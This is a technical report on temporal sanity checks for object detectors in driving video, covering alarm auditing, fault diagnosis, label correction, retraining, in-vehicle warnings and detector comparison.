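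Every row uses the same check. When the detector is better, a smaller share of the alarms are real errors because there are fewer errors to find. If that share falls after an update, the detector may have improved.

*TRIM* shows how severe the trade-off can be with a weak signal. Its monitor uses a lidar detector's internal activity to predict whether the detector has missed an object in the current frame, which happened in 15.25% of test frames. Set to catch 95% of these frames, the monitor also flagged 75.9% of the others. About 18% of its alarms were then correct, barely better than the 15.25% it would get by flagging every frame. When set to catch half of the frames with missed objects, it flagged 23.9% of the others, and about 27% of its alarms were correct.

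### Allowing a few bad frames

One way to reduce alarms is to tolerate isolated failures. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a "4 out of 5 frames" rule for an object's class, and the same idea works for existence. Suppose a detector misses a visible object in 5% of frames, independently each time. The chance that it finds the object in all five frames is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The chance that it finds the object in at least four is:

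0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 98%

The stricter rule therefore fails in 23% of five-frame windows and the tolerant one in 2%, ten times fewer.

Real misses are not independent, though, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the usual causes of a miss (distance, glare, a half-hidden body, an odd pose) last for many frames. *TRIM* notes that failures often develop gradually as occlusion increases or the scene becomes more complex. Its monitor also predicted errors half a second ahead about as well as current ones, which the paper says may be partly because errors persist.

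Suppose the detector still misses 5% of frames overall, but after a miss it has a 60% chance of missing the next frame too. It then finds the object in all five frames 87% of the time, and in at least four 93% of the time. So the tolerant rule fails in about 7% of windows, three times as many as if misses were independent. Five misses in a row occur in about one window in 150, compared with one in 3 million with independent misses.

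These extra alarms are useful because a long gap is more dangerous for a vehicle than a single lost frame. An engineer who chose the rule by assuming that missed frames are independent would underestimate both the workload and the danger. It is better to measure how long gaps last in real tracks and base the tolerance on that. The tolerance should also be set in seconds rather than frames, since one missed frame lasts 0.04 seconds at 25 frames per second but 0.5 seconds at two frames per second.

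### Auditing the violations

No threshold removes every false alarm, so someone has to audit the alarms to see which are real errors. The audit should use video that was not used to set the thresholds. Otherwise the check will look better than it is.

The program first groups violations into events. A single missed frame can cause violations in up to five overlapping five-frame windows, and one gap can count as both the end of one track and the beginning of another. Counting these separately would give long errors more weight than short ones. A simple rule is to merge violations that involve the same object and are less than a second apart, even if the object's track number changes.

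Next, the engineer draws a random sample of events for each check. Reviewing only the most extreme events helps find errors to fix, but it overstates how often the check is right. For each sampled event, a reviewer watches the video from a few seconds before to a few seconds after, with the raw detections and track numbers drawn on it, and attributes the event to the detector, the tracker or an exceptional scene. Reviewers should also be able to answer "cannot tell", because a distant pedestrian may be too blurred for even a person to recognize. Some events have two causes, so reviewers need a rule in advance, such as counting a detector error whenever the raw detections contain one. Having two people judge some of the same events shows how consistently reviewers apply the rule.

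Suppose 80 of 100 sampled events turn out to be detector errors. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true share:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 71% to 87%. Finding 20 errors in 25 reviewed events would give 61% to 91%, and finding 320 in 400 would give 76% to 84%. A hundred events per check is therefore a reasonable start, and halving the interval's width takes about four times as many.

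The formula assumes independent events. If one unlabelled billboard causes thirty violations in a recording, they provide little more evidence than a single violation. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of events per recording and ρ is how strongly their causes are correlated. With ten events from each of ten recordings and ρ = 0.2, the 100 events provide about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 64% and 90%. Taking one or two events from each of many recordings avoids most of this loss.

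The engineer can use the split between causes to decide what to change. If tracker errors are the most common cause, the linking needs to be improved, and if exceptional scenes are, the check needs another exception. Either change needs to be tested on a fresh sample, because the engineer designed the change to fix the events in the old one.

### Estimating the errors that the check missed

To estimate how many errors the check missed, a reviewer has to examine a random sample of unflagged frames, because reviewing flagged events can't reveal those errors. The review has to cover the whole image, since an object that the detector never found has no track.

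This takes a lot of reviewing when errors are rare. For example, suppose the check from the middle row of the table is run on 100,000 cases, and reviewers confirm 600 of the errors it flags. Another 400 errors are among the 98,905 unflagged cases, but the engineer doesn't know that. Reviewing 500 unflagged cases would turn up about two errors. The 95% interval for the number missed would then be about 50 to 1,400, so the check could be catching anywhere from 30% to 93% of all errors. Reviewing 5,000 cases and finding 20 errors would narrow that range to between 50% and 71%.

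The engineer can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, for example in crowded scenes or where a second detector disagrees. Each error found there must then count for less. If reviewers see one in ten crowded frames and one in a hundred others, an error in a crowded frame counts as ten errors and an error elsewhere counts as a hundred. The sample still needs some ordinary frames, because otherwise the estimate will leave out errors that nobody expected.

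### Letting software identify the fault

Reviewers spend most of their time assigning each violation to a cause, and software can do part of this work. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) combine many unreliable tests to infer which part of a vehicle's perception software has failed. They use a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the faults that could make it fail.

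Suppose the lidar and radar agree on how many objects are ahead, but the camera disagrees with both. One disagreement alone wouldn't show which sensor's detector was wrong. Together, the three results suggest that the camera's detector is wrong, because that single error would explain them all. Antonante and colleagues' deterministic method searches for the smallest set of failures that explains the failed tests.

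Their probabilistic method also allows for false alarms and missed failures. In their formula, the chance that a test passes is the product of one factor for each possible failure it covers. The factor is 1 − d if the failure is present and 1 − a if it is absent, where d is the chance of detecting the failure and a is the chance of a false alarm. With d = 0.9, a = 0.05 and a 5% prior chance that each detector is wrong, the three results above give about an 80% probability that only the camera's detector has failed, and an 18% probability that nothing has failed and both disagreements are false alarms.

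They tested the methods in a simulator on Baidu's Apollo driving software, using camera, lidar and radar detectors and a module that merges their results. Eighteen tests compared pairs of outputs for missing or phantom objects, wrong classes, and positions at least 2.5 metres apart. The table gives the accuracy of each method over all possible failures.

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Blame everything that a failed test covers | 84.9% |
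| Blame the less reliable source, in an order fixed beforehand | 92.4% |
| Smallest set of failures | 91.1% |
| Probabilistic method | 93.3% |

The probabilistic method's accuracy is less than one percentage point higher than that of a fixed ranking of the sources, on a test set of only 165 samples. Accuracy also counts every failure that a method correctly rules out. The paper reports a precision of 85% and a recall of 67% for the probabilistic method, so it missed about a third of the failures.

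Adding tests that compare successive moments, such as whether an obstacle has disappeared while still in view, barely changed the overall accuracy (93.6%). But for failures in the modules' outputs, the best precision rose from around 90% to 97%. These tests may therefore be more useful here for avoiding false alarms than for finding more failures.

The 2.5-metre threshold has a subtler weakness. A position counts as wrong if it is more than 2.5 metres from the truth, and the test fails if two sensors' positions are more than 2.5 metres apart. If the camera places a car 1.5 metres too far left and the lidar places it 1.5 metres too far right, the positions are 3 metres apart and the test fails, although neither counts as wrong. If both sensors place the car 4 metres too far left, the test passes even though both positions are wrong.

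More generally, the method fails when detectors make the same error. In one simulated scene, the radar detected a deer crossing the road and the camera did not, so the monitor correctly reported a camera failure 7.2 seconds before the collision. Then the deer left the radar's view and entered the lidar's. The lidar's detector also missed the deer, so its output matched the camera's, and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. Antonante and colleagues note that a better test could have predicted that the deer was unlikely to have disappeared, which is the sanity condition on existence.

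Their probability formula doesn't capture this problem. It gives a test a higher chance of failing when both detectors are wrong than when only one is, but two detectors that miss the same deer agree perfectly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that comparing sensors can also fail when software freezes or delays the data before it is merged, or when bad weather combines with a worn sensor.

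The same reasoning could sort violations from a single camera. One test would link the boxes again and repeat the check, as with networks that do their own tracking. Another would run a second detector on the frames with the gap. If it finds the missing object, the first detector probably failed, and if it finds a van in front of the object, the van explains the gap. Two detectors trained on similar images will miss some of the same objects, so their agreement is weak evidence that nothing was there. The audited events can supply the detection and false-alarm rates for each test, and reviewers can then concentrate on the events that the tests leave undecided.

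Newer work uses evidence beyond disagreement. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception software would output under each possible fault, then chooses robot movements that make those predictions easier to tell apart. This works only while the robot is running. For recorded video, *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) offers a way to decide which suspected errors to review first. It generates plausible versions of the scene without the suspected error and estimates how much more dangerous the vehicle's plan would be in them. A phantom box behind the vehicle would then rank below a missed pedestrian ahead, even if the box violated its check by a wider margin.

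## Using violations to correct labels, retrain detectors and warn a moving vehicle

Once an audit has shown that a check mostly finds detector errors, engineers can have people label the frames it flags, or have software correct them automatically, and retrain the detector on either set of labels. They can also run the check on the vehicle to give warnings. In 2019, USC Viterbi described retraining and real-time monitoring as future plans for TQTL. Researchers who wrote their checks as ordinary code had already begun retraining detectors, after auditing the violations by hand.

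### How often a violation was a real error

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues audited four checks in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. The "flicker" check finds objects that vanish and soon return, and the "appear" check finds objects that are present only briefly. "Multibox" finds three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily. "Agree" projects the boxes from a lidar detector onto the camera image and reports any that no camera box overlaps. The camera detector was SSD, trained on still photographs. They ran the first three checks on night-time street video and the last on nuScenes, which has two frames per second, too few for the flicker check.

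Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, looked for detections that last a single frame. For each detection with a confidence of at least 0.8, their program searched the neighbouring frames for the most similar-looking image patch. If no detection in those frames had an IoU of at least 0.2 with that patch, the program treated the original detection as a phantom. They also treated one-frame gaps in otherwise continuous tracks as misses.

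| Violation | Objects | Cases reviewed | Detector errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flicker | Vehicles | 50 | 96% |
| Appear | Vehicles | 50 | 88% |
| Multibox | Vehicles | 50 | 100% |
| Agree | Vehicles | 50 | 98% |
| Isolated detection | Faces | 511 | 89% |
| Isolated detection | Pedestrians | 328 | 74% |
| One-frame gap | Faces | 300 | 94% |
| One-frame gap | Pedestrians | 300 | 83% |

All 50 flicker cases and all 50 appear cases contained an error by the detector or in the linking of boxes. Linking errors alone explained two of the flicker cases and six of the appear cases. The detector therefore erred in 88% of the appear cases, but with only 50 cases, the 95% interval runs from 76% to 94%.

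The pedestrian results are weaker. Of the 328 supposed phantoms, 244 were phantoms, 21 were ambiguous, and the other 63 were presumably real people. Jin and colleagues found these videos by searching YouTube for footage filmed while driving or walking, so the camera was usually moving.

These audits tested old detectors. SSD dates from 2016, and Jin and colleagues mostly used Faster R-CNN, from 2015. SSD also performed poorly on the night-time street, with an mAP of 34.4%. The same checks would probably have lower precision on a better detector.

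A check with high precision can also miss many errors. Kang and colleagues bought human labels for 1,000 random frames of the street video and found 32 wrong classes among 469 boxes. A check that each vehicle kept its class caught only four. Because the frames were chosen at random, many vehicles may have had only one labelled box. The check also passes any vehicle that has the same wrong class in every frame.

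### Choosing frames for people to label

The usual method is to label frames where the detector's confidence is low. Checks can find errors that this method misses. In the street video, some errors the checks found had higher confidence than 94% of all boxes.

When several checks flag different frames, an engineer has to divide the labelling budget among them. Kang and colleagues' method first samples evenly from the checks. After each round of labelling and retraining, it measures how much each check's violations have fallen and takes more frames from the checks with the largest falls. Within a check, it favours the more severe violations. It reserves a quarter of the budget for sampling evenly from all the checks, and if no check's violations fall by at least 1%, it goes back to choosing random or low-confidence frames.

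On the street video, this method reached an mAP of 62% with 40% fewer labels than either random or low-confidence selection. At 100 frames a round, that probably means 300 frames instead of 500. After five rounds, it led by 1.5 percentage points. Each trial ran only twice because of the cost, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

The method assumes that fewer violations mean a more accurate detector. This is reasonable when people supply the labels, because training on correct labels shouldn't make a detector consistently wrong. The assumption is riskier when software supplies the labels.

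Two more recent selection methods use signals that don't require tracks, so they don't depend on a tracker's identity numbers. *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection* (2025) compares a detector's results on altered copies of the same scan. This could expose an object that the detector misses in every original frame, which no check on tracks can do. In *FrameScope*, Zhu and Yoon (2025) estimate how much labelling a frame would improve the detector, giving more weight to frames from fast-changing scenes.

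### Retraining without new human labels

Software can also correct the flagged frames. By default, Kang and colleagues' library gives an object the class it was assigned most often. To fill a gap, the engineer supplies a rule, such as averaging the object's positions in the nearby frames. Kang and colleagues retrained SSD on 1,000 frames of the street video, of which 750 had violated the flicker check, and its mAP rose from 34.4% to 49.9%. On nuScenes, filling in camera boxes from the lidar detector raised mAP from 10.6% to 14.1%.

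The first gain is large, but its cause is unclear. SSD had never trained on this street, and the experiment did not include a detector retrained on its own uncorrected boxes from the same frames. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from training on images of the street rather than from the corrections. Human labels also seem to have been more useful, since 500 or fewer human-labelled frames took the detector to 62%.

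Jin and colleagues did make that comparison. Their table below gives the miss rate for pedestrians (the share missed, averaged over several rates of false detections) and the average precision for faces of medium difficulty.

| Training of Faster R-CNN | Pedestrian miss rate | Face average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels | 23.8% | 0.850 |
| Original labels, trained for longer | 22.4% | 0.852 |
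| Plus video, with every confident detection taken as correct | Slightly better than the original | 0.790 |
| Plus video, with isolated detections taken as background | 18.8% | 0.853 |
| Plus video, with one-frame gaps filled | 19.4% | 0.864 |
| Plus both kinds of corrected video | 18.7% | 0.864 |

The extra video made the face detector much worse when used without the correction, but the corrected video left it as good as or slightly better than before. The pedestrian detector gained 5.1 points, of which 1.4 came from longer training alone and 3.7 from the corrected video.

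The method did not help every detector. RetinaNet, a stronger face detector, became slightly worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that its training rule, which gives extra weight to difficult examples, magnified the effect of the wrong labels. SDS-RCNN, a stronger pedestrian detector, had its lowest miss rate, 8.7%, with the filled gaps alone. Adding the isolated detections raised this to 9.1%. The gains were inconsistent on a set of face photographs that differed from the training images.

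Isolated detections can do harm partly because of how the program uses them in training. It gives the network the boxes that persisted over time as labels and treats the rest of the image as background. This corrects the phantom detection, but it also teaches the network that any person it missed in that frame is background.

### Finding objects that the annotators missed

Most checks look for implausible tracks, but a very plausible track can also reveal an error if no annotator labelled the object. Fixy, from a team at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute, searches for such tracks. It runs a lidar detector over the recording, links the boxes by overlap and discards every track that includes a human label. It then ranks the remaining tracks by:

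score = sum of ln(likelihood of each measurement) / number of measurements

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* gives the example of a truck detected in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. If the likelihoods of these measurements, estimated from existing labels, are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the track's score is the mean of their natural logarithms, −1.17. Using the mean lets Fixy compare short tracks with long ones. To search for detector errors instead, Fixy replaces each likelihood with one minus the likelihood, so that the strangest tracks rank first.

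The team tried Fixy on labels that commercial suppliers had already checked. Fixy found unlabeled objects in 32 of 46 scenes from a dataset published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. Among its ten highest-ranked candidates, 69% were real omissions, compared with 39% for a handwritten consistency check that ranked candidates by confidence. The advantage was small in a scene from the team's own vehicles, 76% compared with 71%.

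The Lyft figure covers only the scenes in which the team found errors. If the other 14 scenes had each produced ten false candidates, precision would have been about 48%. That precision may still be useful to an auditor, because judging ten candidates takes far less time than searching a whole scene.

To estimate how many unlabelled objects Fixy misses, the team searched one 15-second scene exhaustively. They found 24, and Fixy had ranked 18 of them among the top ten for their class. In the team's own data, Fixy also found a motorcycle that an earlier internal audit had overlooked and that was visible for less than a second between other vehicles. However, Fixy can find an unlabelled object only if the lidar detector detects it.

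The same work also looked for errors that the 2020 checks miss. In five Lyft scenes, the team removed every detector error that the flicker, appear and multibox checks had found, then used Fixy to rank what remained. Of the ten highest-ranked tracks per scene, 82% were errors, some with confidence as high as 95%. Many of these errors were tracks without gaps whose boxes overlapped from frame to frame but changed in unlikely ways.

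### Automatic labelling from whole recordings

Current labelling systems go further and build most of the training labels from tracks. *MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the chipmaker Qualcomm for three-dimensional boxes. A tracker runs forward through the recording, as it would on a vehicle. A second pass works backward, using later frames to correct earlier positions, fill gaps and reconnect broken tracks.

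They trained the same detector on different mixtures of human and automatic labels from Waymo's driving dataset:

| Labels used for training | mAP |
| --- | --- |
| 100% human | 67.4 |
| 25% human, the rest from corrected tracks | 65.3 |
| 10% human, the rest from corrected tracks | 62.4 |
| 10% human, the rest from uncorrected tracks | 59.1 |
| 10% human, nothing else | 53.6 |

With 10% human labels, adding uncorrected tracks gained 5.5 points, and correcting them gained another 3.3. This is good evidence that looking at later frames improves the labels, because only the correction differed between the two results. But when Ahuja and colleagues used uncorrected tracks to adjust the tracker itself, it performed worse than with no adjustment. Corrected tracks gave 73% of the benefit of human labels.

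*A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes* (2026) reports that CTRL, an earlier system that refines whole tracks, was more accurate than human annotators on Waymo's data. The quality of the tracks limits all such methods. *AutoExpert* (2025) uses tracks to adjust the confidence of automatic labels. It reports that this stops working in crowds when a tracker follows people in the 2D image, because the tracker keeps losing them and starting new tracks. AutoExpert's own tracker works in 3D.

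Simple clean-up rules are also common. *Revisiting Multi-Object Tracking Baselines* (2026) fills gaps of up to 10 frames on DanceTrack and 20 on a sports dataset, then deletes short tracks. *FATE* (2026) keeps an automatic label only if its track lasts at least 0.3 seconds, which is 6 frames at 20 frames per second or 12 at 40. Deleting shorter tracks can teach a detector to ignore people who were visible only briefly.

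### When a correction makes the labels worse

Wrong labels can also be consistent. The USC account describes a detector that classified a cyclist as a pedestrian because the tyre, from behind, looked like a thin vertical line. Suppose a distant cyclist rides away from the camera and passes behind a lamp post in frame 3. A detector with this weakness might produce the following results.

| Frame | Truth | Detector | After correction |
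| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| 2 | Cyclist | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
| 3 | Cyclist hidden by the post | No box | Pedestrian |
| 4 | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| 5 | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |

Three of the four boxes are labelled pedestrian, so the majority rule changes frame 2 to match. If the boxes' centres are at 400, 410, 430 and 440 pixels, interpolation adds the missing box at 420, on top of the lamp post. The detector was right in frames 2 and 3. After the correction every frame is wrong, but the track passes the checks on class and existence. A detector trained on these labels would learn that cyclists seen from behind are pedestrians and, from frame 3, that a lamp post can also be a pedestrian.

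Voting can correct occasional class errors, but not persistent ones. If each frame has an independent 20% chance of a wrong class, and there are only two classes, the majority over five frames is wrong only 6% of the time. If the detector is wrong in 60% of frames, as it might be for cyclists seen from behind, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. If 20% of objects have the wrong class in every frame, voting changes nothing. *ALISE* (2025) uses voting across neighbouring lidar scans to refine automatic labels, which should work well against brief noise but not against lasting errors.

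Evidence from outside the track can catch some of these mistakes. Ahuja and colleagues found that phantom detections on fixed structures pass movement-based filters because they are consistent. Their system compares each track with a second network's labels for the lidar points inside it. If most of the points in a "car" track are labeled as truck, the system changes the track's class instead of deleting the track. The second network needs human labels for training.

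Filled gaps also need a test. The Qualcomm system rejects a filled path that would require the object to accelerate too sharply, and it never fills very long gaps. Without the acceleration test, breaks in tracks fell from 132 to 114, but identity switches rose from 31 to 36 and overall accuracy dropped slightly. Ahuja and colleagues prefer to leave a gap because a wrong box takes a human annotator more work to repair than a missing one. The acceleration test would not have caught the box on the lamp post, since the cyclist's movement was smooth.

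Software can carry labels forward from one human-labelled frame and backward from the next. *Repurposing Video Diffusion Transformers for Cross-View Temporal Object Correspondence* (2026) does this for video from head-mounted cameras and reports frequent errors when hands hide objects or the view changes quickly. If the forward and backward labels for a frame disagree, a person should review that frame.

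The safest automatic correction is often to leave the doubtful region out of training, so that it counts neither as an object nor as background. In the example, that would discard frame 3 and the uncertain classes but keep the four boxes' positions. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) trains two networks that filter out unreliable boxes for each other. It found that adding a few human labels substantially improved the results. Some human labels should be reserved for testing, because only an independent test can show whether a retrained detector became more accurate or just more consistent.

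### Warning a moving vehicle

A check running in a moving vehicle can use only the frames up to the present. It has to raise an alarm while the object is still missing, because a warning is no longer useful once the object returns.

Waiting for two more missed frames before raising an alarm removes many false alarms. If each missed frame has a 60% chance of being followed by another, as in the example on tolerating bad frames, only 36% of gaps reach a third frame. A check that waits for the third miss would therefore raise 64% fewer alarms than one that reacts to the first. At ten frames per second, the wait adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If it starts braking 0.2 seconds late, it will still be moving at 8 metres per second when it reaches the point where it would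 otherwise have stopped.

Where the check reads its data also affects how much warning it gives. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A check on the tracker's output would detect the disappearance only five frames before the crash, while a check on the raw detections that raised an alarm at the third miss would give eleven frames of warning.

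The mildest response to a missing object is to keep its box briefly, as *Albireo* does. In its pilot tests, keeping boxes for five or eight frames reduced accuracy because the boxes remained after the objects had gone. For a vehicle, an outdated box may be safer than no box, but it could also cause needless braking.

The vehicle can also check another sensor. If radar still detects something where the missing pedestrian should be, that is good reason for the software to keep planning around her. Slowing down gives the vehicle more time to check and shortens its braking distance, from 25 metres at 20 metres per second to about 20 metres at 18 metres per second.

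Hard braking needs stronger evidence. It is worthwhile only if:

share of alarms that are real × harm avoided > share that are false × harm from a needless stop

If one alarm in six is real, stopping for every alarm does more good than harm only if the average harm avoided by stopping for a real one is more than five times the harm from a needless stop, including the risk of a rear-end collision. These quantities are hard to estimate. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, calls the effect of perception errors on the safety of the whole system an unsolved problem.

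The work on sanity checks has not tested responding to violations in a moving vehicle. Balakrishnan and colleagues left warnings and vehicle control to future work. Kang and colleagues suggested that a violation could shut down an autopilot, but said they had not thoroughly evaluated their checks in real-time systems. Neither group reports how often false alarms would stop the vehicle.

The closest evidence comes from monitors of other parts of a robot. *Dual Stress* (2026) monitors software that steers around obstacles. It reran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and 82 no longer happened, which shows the alarms came early enough to be useful. But it didn't compare this with braking at other times, and it couldn't measure needless stops because it tested only collisions.

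*RESCUE* (2026) measures the effect of false alarms on robots whose networks turn camera images and instructions into movements. After an alarm, the robot stops and restarts its task. In one set of tasks, the monitor caught 88% of failures but also interrupted 7.25% of successful runs. Stopping would have saved effort overall only if that rate had been 1.01% or lower. Even if the monitor had recognised every failure at the start, the limit would have been only about 3%. A false-alarm rate that looks low in a test of the monitor can therefore be too high for the response it triggers. The same calculation applies to vehicles, but the limits would be different because a crash does far more harm than a failed robot task.

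A vehicle can tolerate many more false alarms when it only records the event than when it brakes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) evaluates a monitor for missed people at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At ten frames per second, that could mean 1,800 flagged frames an hour, which is far too many for braking, but a program that groups them into clips can handle them. The vehicle can keep the last few seconds of video in memory, wait to see whether the object returns, and save the frames from both sides of the gap. Zhu and Yoon's system saves bandwidth by selecting frames on the vehicle and sending only those to a larger model for labelling. A vehicle could send its saved violations the same way, preferably with some going to human annotators, since the larger model may make the same mistakes as the detector.

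## Comparing detectors by their violations, and the errors that no check sees

An engineer choosing between two detectors can run both on the same unlabelled video and count each one's violations. Researchers have compared detectors this way since at least 2019. But a lower count doesn't always mean fewer errors, because a detector can also have fewer violations if it finds fewer objects or makes the same error in every frame.

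### YOLO against SqueezeDet in 2019

Balakrishnan and colleagues monitored TQTL conditions on the output of YOLO and SqueezeDet for driving videos. According to USC Viterbi, the detectors most commonly missed objects or misclassified them, and they also often reported phantom objects.

*Key Indicators to Assess the Performance of LiDAR-Based Perception Algorithms*, a literature review by Karri, Machado da Silva and Velhote Correia (2023), mentions only one difference between the results of YOLO and SqueezeDet, and it favours YOLO. SqueezeDet reported a number of phantoms with high confidence before the confidence fell sharply. Both detectors labelled cyclists as pedestrians on several occasions, and both detected objects sporadically, with confidence that soon fell.

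This is weak evidence for ranking the detectors. Neither the review nor the university's account gives violation counts. Karri and colleagues also say the two detectors were trained on different datasets, so the phantoms could come from SqueezeDet's training images rather than its design.

The error that both detectors made is more useful to an engineer. The review suggests that KITTI may have too few images of cyclists seen from directly in front or behind, where they can look like pedestrians. Adding such images to the training data could help either detector.

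### Pedestrians in fog and at night

*Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions* (Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary YOLO with IA-YOLO, a version for bad weather. In IA-YOLO, a small network uses a reduced copy of each image to adjust filters for properties such as fog, contrast and sharpness. YOLOv3 then detects objects in the filtered image.

Their one condition was that if the detector reports a pedestrian with confidence of at least 0.3, its confidence in that pedestrian must stay above 0.25 for the next four frames. They tested this condition on ten unlabelled clips from YouTube dashcam videos, each showing a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. A positive score means the condition held.

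| Clip | Ordinary YOLO | IA-YOLO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fog 1 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| Fog 2 | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| Fog 3 | −0.25 | 0.29 |
| Fog 4 | −0.25 | 0.51 |
| Night 1 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Night 2 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Night 3 | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Night 4 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Night 5 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Night 6 | −0.25 | 0.18 |

Ordinary YOLO failed in six of the ten clips and IA-YOLO in none, and IA-YOLO scored higher in every clip. If each detector were equally likely to score higher in any given clip, one of them would score higher in all ten only 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰). Ten clips can give such a clear result because both detectors processed the same clips, so a difficult clip was difficult for both.

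It is less clear how much better IA-YOLO's detections are. A score of −0.25 corresponds to a confidence of zero, which presumably means the detector lost the pedestrian. The score reflects only the worst frame, so it doesn't show how long this lasted.

The positive scores depend on how confident each detector tends to be. In the fifth night clip, both detectors kept the pedestrian, but IA-YOLO was more confident. Adding 0.2 to all of ordinary YOLO's confidence scores in that clip would raise its result from 0.29 to 0.49 without changing any of its boxes.

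Ordinary YOLO could fail in fog only because it had detected a pedestrian. If it had detected no one, it would have passed all four clips. IA-YOLO must have reported a pedestrian in every clip, because a clip with no reported pedestrians would score +∞, but its scores don't show that its boxes were on the person crossing the road. Mallick and colleagues also mention cases where IA-YOLO's confidence fell too low in one of the consecutive frames, which is hard to reconcile with ten passes.

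Both comparisons are dated, since SqueezeDet and YOLOv3 came out before 2019. No one seems to have published a comparison of current detectors by their TQTL or STPL violations, though the method would work for them too. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also suggest using it to test whether software that removes rain from images improves detection.

### Making the counts comparable

A detector that finds more objects has more chances to violate a check. Suppose a video shows 60 nearby pedestrians and 40 distant ones. Detector A finds only the nearby ones, and their tracks contain 30 gaps. Detector B finds the same 60 pedestrians with the same 30 gaps, but also finds the 40 distant ones, whose tracks contain another 80 gaps.

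Detector B does everything detector A does and finds 40 more people, yet it has 110 gap violations and A has 30. Dividing by the number of tracked people doesn't correct the comparison, because B still has 1.1 gaps per person and A has 0.5.

A fairer comparison uses only the pedestrians that both detectors find at some point, which gives 30 gaps for each detector. The engineer can then list the objects that only one detector found and have people review a sample of them, since some may be phantoms.

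Both detectors also need the same tracker and the same check thresholds. Their confidence thresholds are harder to match, because a confidence of 0.5 can mean different things for different detectors. One solution is to set each threshold so that the two detectors return the same number of boxes per frame. Repeating the comparison at several box counts would show whether the result depends on the count.

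### Whether steadier detectors are more accurate

*On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* measures flicker with a "fragment error":

fragment error = number of changes between found and missed / (number of frames − 1)

It then averages the result over all objects. If a detector finds an object in a fraction p of frames, independently in each frame, the expected fragment error is 2 × p × (1 − p).

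| Share of frames in which the detector finds the object | Expected fragment error |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0 |

Flicker is therefore worst for objects that the detector finds half the time. Raising the detection rate from 10% to 50% nearly triples the flicker, and raising it from 50% to 90% brings the flicker back to its original level. Fewer gaps probably mean better detection for large, clear objects, which a good detector nearly always finds, but a better detector may produce more gaps for small or dark ones. Real misses come in runs, which lowers all the values in the table but doesn't change this pattern.

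The same paper compared accuracy with steadiness for Faster R-CNN and an older detector without a neural network. It processed each detector's output in eight ways on 16 videos, which gave 256 results. Accuracy correlated relatively weakly with flicker and with two measures of how much the boxes shake. But the paper shows only the absolute values of the correlations, so it is unclear whether the more accurate results were steadier or less steady. The 256 results also contain much less information than 256 independent ones would, because they come from only two detectors and 16 videos.

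Comparing processing methods is more informative because it changes one thing at a time. Detectors usually produce several overlapping boxes for an object and keep the most confident. Averaging those boxes instead improved both accuracy and steadiness. Copying detections into neighbouring frames, adjusted for movement, improved accuracy and reduced flicker but had mixed effects on shaking. Averaging each box with the output of a simple tracker made the boxes steadier but barely changed accuracy. An engineer who compared only violations could therefore mistake a smoothing step for a better detector.

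Later work has reused the paper's three measures, all of which need labels. *Integrated Object Detection and Tracking with Tracklet-Conditioned Detection* (2018) extends them to the output of trackers by finding the best match for each labelled track. *An Analysis of Deep Object Detectors For Diver Detection* (2020) applies the measures of shaking to diver detectors.

### Estimating accuracy without labelling the new video

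A different kind of steadiness predicts accuracy better. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) runs the detector twice on each image, the second time with dropout, which sets some of the values inside the network to zero at random. It then matches the two sets of boxes with the Hungarian algorithm and averages the overlap between matched boxes. Boxes that hardly move between the two runs are more likely to be accurate.

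To convert this stability score into an estimate of mAP, they started with ten labelled datasets of vehicles and made 50 altered versions of each. They calculated the score and the true mAP for the versions of nine datasets and fitted a straight line:

estimated mAP = a × stability score + b

They then applied the line to the tenth dataset as if it had no labels, and repeated this for each dataset in turn (pedestrian detection had nine datasets). The table gives the average error for the detector RetinaNet, in percentage points of mAP. The last row is a baseline, calculated for this report from the true values, that uses the mean mAP of the other datasets as its estimate, without using the images.

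| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box stability | 2.25 | 3.29 |
| Best method based on confidence | 4.46 | 3.42 |
| Difference between training and test images | 7.02 | 3.76 |
| Mean of the other datasets | 5.0 | 5.8 |

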